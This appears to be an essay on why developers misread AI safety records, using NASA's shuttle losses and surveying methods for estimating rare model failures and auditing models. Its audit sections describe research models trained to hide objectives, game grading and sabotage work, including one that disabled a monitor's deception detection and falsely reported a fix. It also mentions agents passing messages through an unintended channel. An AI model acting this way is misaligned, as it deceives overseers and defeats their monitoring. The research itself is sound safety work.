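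The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the Challenger launch as a case of misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She found instead that people had followed NASA's procedures. Engineers could examine the seals only after a shuttle came back. They fixed what had gone wrong, and because the next shuttle came back too, the fix seemed to work. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (enlarged edition, 2015; first published 1996), Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gradually accepts departures from its own standards. Each time NASA accepted some damage, that damage became part of the standard for judging the next flight.

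An organisation can also improve its record by changing what counts as a failure. Feynman reported that aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. For the shuttle's main engines, NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

Feynman drew a more measured conclusion from an improving record. The space shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. He accepted that engineers had apparently solved many of the problems, but still guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise, a risk of about one in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's managers put the risk at one in 100,000.

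In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven after insulating foam from the fuel tank struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights with usable images. NASA treated the damage as a maintenance problem. When a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers gave the event a lower status than earlier ones. They later postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. Nobody had tested what such foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

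The Board's findings closely match Vaughan's theory, but they do not independently confirm it because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the relevant chapter. Overconfidence from misreading the record was also only part of the problem. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, from the Rogers Commission's official Challenger inquiry, found that the people who decided to launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems and would probably have decided differently if they had.

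### Near misses in experiments

Investigators studied these decisions because they ended in disaster, and other organisations may have accepted similar oddities without harm. Experiments avoid this selection bias by showing people the same decision with different outcomes.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees, and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss, in which chance helped prevent failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

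In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is small, so this choice could be sensible. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, asking developers to estimate that probability would not reveal the whole effect, because they might give the same number as before and still take more risk.

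Luck seems to have a similar effect even when people know it is luck. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (2025), participants guessed the results of coin tosses, then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. They could take 25 cents for certain or choose from a scale of harder targets that paid up to $8 for five correct guesses. The bet with the highest average payoff was always at least three correct, which paid $1 if it succeeded. But participants who had guessed well earlier tended to make riskier bets. One of the experiments, which used a cruder measure of risk-taking, did not detect this.

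These results make false confidence plausible among AI developers, but none of the experiments tested developers. Developers also have much more data than the shuttle programme had, which should help when failures are common enough to appear in it.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI's account of GPT-2 is an example of a developer using its record to judge how cautious to be. In 2025, OpenAI described its decision to hold the model back as "outsized caution" and attributed that caution to its old expectation that AGI would arrive suddenly.

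Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had helped plan the release. He praised most of the company's post but disputed this part (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, just as its current policy recommends, and that it hadn't done so because it expected a sudden jump. He thought the post was setting up a burden of proof under which people "need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and without that evidence the company would keep shipping. He called this a very dangerous way to think about advanced AI.

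OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. It states no such rule in its post, where it recommends acting before risks fully materialise, even when nobody can yet observe them in real use. In 2023 it had also promised to be more cautious than many users would like as its systems approached AGI. Brundage was objecting to what the GPT-2 passage implied. The wording of that passage seems to have changed. In the version Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI "didn't release the model", but on the published page it "initially didn't", which is closer to Brundage's account.

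A harmless outcome is weak evidence that a precaution was unnecessary. Suppose releasing GPT-2 all at once had a 5% chance of causing serious misuse. Waiting might then have been wise, but 95 times out of 100 there would have been no serious misuse and the wait would have looked foolish. OpenAI's view that its caution was unnecessary has some support beyond hindsight, though, because many academic researchers called its fears overblown at the time.

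The burden of proof matters most when the record can't settle the question. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a month and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. The safeguard is worth keeping if the monthly chance of disaster without it is more than one in 10,000. By the rule of three, to show that the chance is lower, developers would have to go without the safeguard for about 30,000 months, or 2,500 years, and have no disaster. A clean record with the safeguard in place would not help, since the safeguard might be why the record is clean. Those who want to remove the safeguard therefore can't prove that it is useless, though its supporters may also be unable to prove that it is needed.

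If the harm would cost only $5 million, a little over a year without the safeguard would be enough. For harms of that size, developers can reasonably remove a precaution and see what happens. They also have good reason to do so, because excess caution has drawbacks too. A filter that wrongly blocks one request in a thousand would turn away a million legitimate requests a day if it handled a billion. If a developer never treated experience as evidence against a safeguard, it would never correct its early mistakes.

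Experience with earlier models also has to apply to the new one. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and changes are small, but he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always be that similar.

### When experience lowers confidence

Experience can make developers more cautious, as it did twice at OpenAI in 2026. The company paused its long-running model, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring access. It also paused some of its reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in.

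But both pauses followed failures that were hard to ignore. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledged that NASA also responded firmly to alarming problems. NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked parts that could clearly destroy a shuttle. During the same years, it kept flying despite foam strikes, which had become familiar. An organisation can therefore take obvious dangers seriously and still underestimate the ones it has grown used to.

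The events before the break-in look more like a failure of communication than complacency. As at NASA before Challenger, some staff had seen warning signs, but these did not affect the decisions of those in charge.

OpenAI took its experience with the long-running model as support for iterative deployment. But if a release with no visible failures and a failure caught in time both count in favour of the policy, it's hard to see what would count against it. One useful test is how often outsiders discover a serious failure before the developer does. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so that incident should lower confidence in OpenAI's monitoring at the time.

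### What developers could publish

A developer could make its record much harder to misread by also publishing the share of failures its monitor caught in each period. Suppose it announces that dangerous replies have fallen from 50 per million to 5. If its monitor caught 90% of them in the earlier period but only 45% in the later one, the true rate fell from about 56 per million to about 11, which is still a large improvement, but fivefold rather than tenfold. Readers would also need to know whether the definition of a dangerous reply had changed, as NASA's definition of a failed engine did.

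When a developer reports that it found no cases of a failure, it should give the detection floor, which is the lowest rate its method can reliably detect. For example, instead of "none found", it could write "none found in 700,000 conversations, by a method that could miss anything rarer than one in 35,000". It should also list the traffic it did not examine, such as private chats and use through other companies' products, and estimate roughly what share of total traffic that is. Otherwise, readers may assume that the result covers everyone.

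Forecasts are a good check on overconfidence if the developer records them before a release and publishes the results afterwards, including the bad ones. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, so readers could see how far off their worst forecast was. But even a long run of accurate forecasts is evidence only about the kinds of failure the developer thought to forecast.

Publishing such details could show attackers what isn't monitored. A developer could give the most sensitive ones to an independent auditor and publish the rest. It could also state before a release which results would make it remove a safeguard and which would make it stop. Staff would then be less able to adjust the standard after each lucky escape, as NASA's reviewers did with the O-rings.

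## Methods that look for failures ordinary use does not reveal

A developer that publishes its detection floor admits that rarer failures may go undetected. It can use indirect evidence to estimate how likely those failures are, search for them deliberately, or design the system so that they do less harm.

### Forecasting from near misses

A safety test usually records only whether each answer was acceptable. If a model answers 1,000 dangerous questions safely, the test records 1,000 successes, even if some of the questions were much more likely than others to get a bad answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a refusal on the first try may get dangerous instructions on the ten-thousandth.

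Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. They define the elicitation probability of a query (anything a user sends to the model) as the chance that a single answer to it shows a particular behaviour.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in a test set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
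3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Among *n* queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share 1/*n* of queries reach. Putting 1/*n* into the line gives *Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Convert this score back into a probability: *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows. The line approximates the top end of many kinds of data well, but not all.

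Suppose developers test 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the tenth riskiest has one in a million. A real forecast would use all ten of the riskiest queries, but a line through these two points has *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −19.5.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
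| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

If the developers had collected one answer to each of their 1,000 queries, they would almost certainly have seen no failure. But the same line implies about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries that another model had written to extract information about 19 dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated the risk of the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. Overestimates also cause problems, but underestimates are worse here because they give developers false confidence.

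The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This may not hold, because attackers change their approach when an attack fails and people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a popular chatbot handles billions of queries.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. This works if the pattern continues, but it would not continue in a model that misbehaves only when a query contains a certain phrase. The elicitation probability could jump from almost zero to almost one when the phrase appears, and the scores of queries without the phrase might show no sign of this jump.

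### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Developers need millions of answers to a single query to measure a one-in-a-million elicitation probability by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one exact sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. But a model can phrase the same dangerous information in many other ways.

Importance sampling is a cheaper way to count all of them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made an unsafe version of each model they studied by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They calculated the pattern from the difference between the model's activity on unsafe and safe examples. They then collected *k* answers from the unsafe version and estimated how often the original would fail:

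estimated probability = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *h* is 1 if an AI judge classifies answer *xᵢ* as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The original model gives that answer with probability *p*(*xᵢ*), and the unsafe version gives it with probability *q*(*xᵢ*).

Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 answers and the unsafe version fails half the time. There is a 95% chance that 500 answers from the original would contain no failure at all, while 500 from the unsafe version should contain about 250. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely to give each of these bad answers, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure:

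250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500 = 1/10,000

Real answers have different weights, so the estimate is noisier than this. Angell and colleagues could still estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

They also showed how much a one-answer test can miss. They put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B without trying to trick it. When the model gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

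Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each question 25 times, without trying to make it more likely to elicit harm. The probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question to the model Phi-4, it went from less than one in a million to 19%. A developer who repairs a reported failure and tests only the user's exact words could therefore wrongly conclude that a common failure is gone.

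Importance sampling can go wrong without any obvious sign. Suppose half of the original model's bad answers are of a kind that the unsafe version hardly ever gives. Most estimates would then be about half the true risk. Occasionally a run would include one of those answers and give it an enormous weight, making the estimate far too high. The method also relies on a fallible judge, and it needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

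Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) later estimated the probability of rarer events, down to one in a billion, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrain a copy of the model to fail more often, and don't need any examples of the failure to start. In the tests that were easiest to check, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even with retraining included. But those events were simple, such as whether particular tokens appeared, and the models were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters. It is still unclear how well the method would work for a complicated failure in a leading model.

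*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to estimate how often a model fails without using an unsafe version of it. The program starts many answers at once, pauses at intervals and uses the model's internal activity to predict which unfinished answers are heading towards a failure. If one of those carries 1% of the total probability, the program might replace it with ten copies carrying 0.1% each and let each continue differently. It drops some of the ordinary answers and transfers their probability to similar ones. The total stays at 100%, so the estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, though poor predictions make it noisier.

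### Proving that a failure is possible

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. An attacker needs only one input that works, but a developer deciding what to fix first also wants to know how often ordinary users will run into the problem.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method that finds harmful answers to a prompt and gives a guaranteed minimum for their total probability. The method treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The model assigns a probability to each branch, so a program can explore the branches that look most dangerous and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. This total is a minimum because unexplored branches can only increase it.

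In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any answer that contained a listed ingredient as harmful. After generating 1,000 tokens, they could prove that the probability of such an answer was at least four in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no failures, which showed with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 5%. Together, the two results leave a range from four in 10 million to about 5%. The proven minimum establishes that the model can fail this way, but it can't show that the failure is rare.

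### Estimates from outside the model

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and answers, so outsiders can use it on closed models. The researchers searched for runaway answers, which are overly long and waste money and computing power, by working up to the target length in stages.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, a tenth of the prompts produced at least 878 tokens. The researchers then varied those prompts, keeping only variations that still reached 878 tokens. A tenth of this new set reached 1,719. They repeated the process, and a tenth of the next set reached 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives the overall probability:

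0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 answers. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained about one runaway answer, too few for a reliable estimate. For GPT-5.4 on its highest setting, the estimate was about one runaway answer in 76.

These figures come from artificial strings of tokens chosen with the help of a small language model, so they do not describe real use. Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions. Using a different small model to generate the prompts sometimes changed the estimate a hundredfold.

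The method also requires a failure that comes in degrees. An 8,000-token answer is partway to a 20,000-token one, but an agent that has not deleted a database may give no sign of how close it came to deleting one. Yang and colleagues make this point about all-or-nothing outcomes, and they designed their method to guide the search with a separate signal.

### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

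All these estimates require someone to define a behaviour first. In an alignment audit, investigators try to discover what is wrong with a model without being told what to look for. Researchers test audits by giving a model a hidden flaw and seeing whether investigators can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its work was graded and to conceal this objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams of human investigators discovered the objective. The result is encouraging, but human audits are hard to repeat because people who know a model's hidden objective can't be tested on that model again.

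Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They prepared 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess when asked. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

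The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with its best tool. That tool had a second AI model write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. But on the models hardest to audit, success averaged only 22% across all the tools. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any.

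Access to the models' internals had mixed effects. In one of the easier groups, tools that read or changed internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In the groups with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points. The agents often followed false leads or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. For example, one tool found internal signs of programming-competition formats in a model whose hidden behaviour was to write fake solutions that passed tests, but the agents still asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

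Audits did find some behaviour that depended on a narrow context. One group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditing agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the models. When it could make them write the user's next message, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of these models. They wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew which context to test. This is a promising way to find a cue that nobody has thought of, at least when training has left traces of the cue in the model's writing.

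In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical tasks. Its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily a model put its bias into words, so a bias that a model acts on but never mentions would probably be harder to detect.

### Auditing before release

Developers already use audits when deciding whether to release models. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals and other problems before releasing it. Anthropic's auditing agent, Petri, tests a model in many invented scenarios, and Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute has used an early version. The choice of scenarios matters. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results from Petri's first set, which concentrated on high-stakes sabotage, slightly lowered their investigator's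 overall success. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When an auditor asked for a fix to a crashing safety monitor, one of the saboteurs disabled the monitor's detection of deception and reported that the service was fixed.

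A human researcher had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs, using about 2,100 transcripts produced by Petri. He classified all five correctly. Petri's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always noted the sabotage, but that evidence was lost when Petri averaged the scores and combined the summaries. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

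Some of the saboteurs committed obvious sabotage in less than 1% of tests based on real users' coding sessions. The audit still found them because Petri could create situations that provoked the behaviour. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide their sabotage, so the result doesn't show that an audit would catch a model that tried to hide it.

### Starting from the harm

AI developers can begin hazard analysis before they have a model to test. They can start from a possible accident and work backwards to its causes, as the engineers who replaced fly-fix-fly with system safety did.

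Before the assistant that would send one payment in 100 to the wrong account is connected to a bank, an analyst could ask how a customer's money might reach a stranger. For that to happen, the assistant would have to choose the wrong account, the bank accept the payment, and the customer fail to stop it in time. The developer could allow payments only to accounts the customer has already saved, and hold large payments for a day. These limits reduce the harm even if nobody discovers the one-in-100 error rate. They also protect against errors with causes nobody has thought of, as the Therac-20's protective circuits did.

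The weakness of these methods is that somebody has to imagine how the harm could happen. OpenAI's agents left each other messages through a service that the company had provided for installing software. An analyst who listed everything that one agent could write and another could read should have found this route, but a list of the ways agents were supposed to communicate would not have included it.

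A safety case combines such analysis with other evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* similarly argues that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company, and cites the pre-release audits as part of its evidence. Treutlein and colleagues then tested how far people could trust those audits. It is useful to test a safety case this way, by identifying the claims it depends on and trying to disprove them. A case that nobody challenges could make people overconfident, as AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 probably did.

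### What each method can find

| Method | Rare failures | Failures users don't notice | Failures in particular contexts | Failures attackers choose | Failures that need new abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from the riskiest queries | Yes, for a defined behaviour | If the judge recognises them | If test queries include the context | If attacks resemble the test queries | No |
| Importance sampling and similar estimates | Yes, usually one prompt at a time | If the judge recognises them | If someone supplies the context | For a known attack | No |
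| Guaranteed minimum | Proves them possible, not rare | If the judge recognises them | If someone supplies the context | For a known attack | No |
| Black-box estimates in stages | If severity comes in degrees | If a program can measure them | Only those its prompts happen to create | Only by chance | No |
| Audits | If the auditor can provoke them | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Partly, with simulated tools |
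| Hazard analysis and built-in limits | Yes, if someone foresees the harm | Yes, if someone foresees the harm | Yes, if the limits always apply | Unless the attacker gets round the limits | If someone foresees the ability |
| Learning from ordinary use | Only after very many uses | Seldom | In common contexts | Seldom, because attackers keep quiet | Only once the model has them |

Audits and hazard analysis cover the most kinds of failure, but they depend heavily on the investigators' skill and imagination and don't give a reliable probability of failure. The statistical methods give probabilities, but only after somebody has decided what to measure. A developer could use an audit to discover a behaviour and importance sampling to estimate how common it is.

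### Combining deliberate search with deployment

Real use can supply the realistic queries that the statistical methods most need. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases. OpenAI's deployment simulation already replays real conversations but collects only one new reply to each. A developer could pick out the 1,000 riskiest conversations and use importance sampling to estimate the chance of a bad reply to each. This might reveal failures much rarer than the simulation can detect, without collecting more conversations.

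These methods could also help developers check a repair, the last step of learning from deployment. Suppose a user reports a prompt that gets a dangerous answer once in 100 tries. After retraining, 300 safe answers to the same prompt would show only that the rate is probably below 1%. A developer could instead reword the prompt in 25 ways and estimate the risk of each wording before and after retraining. This would show whether retraining had removed the failure, reduced it to one in 10,000 or only moved it to different wording. Eshra and colleagues similarly suggest keeping the failures they find as tests for later versions of the model.

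Data from real use can also help check a safety case. If the case for the payment assistant assumes that customers will spot a wrong payment within a day, the bank can check its records to see how many customers open the notices. If most don't, the developer can change the design before a large payment goes wrong.

Deliberate search can in turn improve monitoring. A developer can't use its existing records to measure how well its monitor detects a failure that has never appeared in them. But it could use an unsafe version of the model to generate several hundred examples of the failure and count how many the monitor flags. These examples might be easier to recognise than the original model's own failures, so the result could be too optimistic. Still, if the monitor missed most of them, the developer would know that a lack of alarms is weak evidence that the failure isn't happening.
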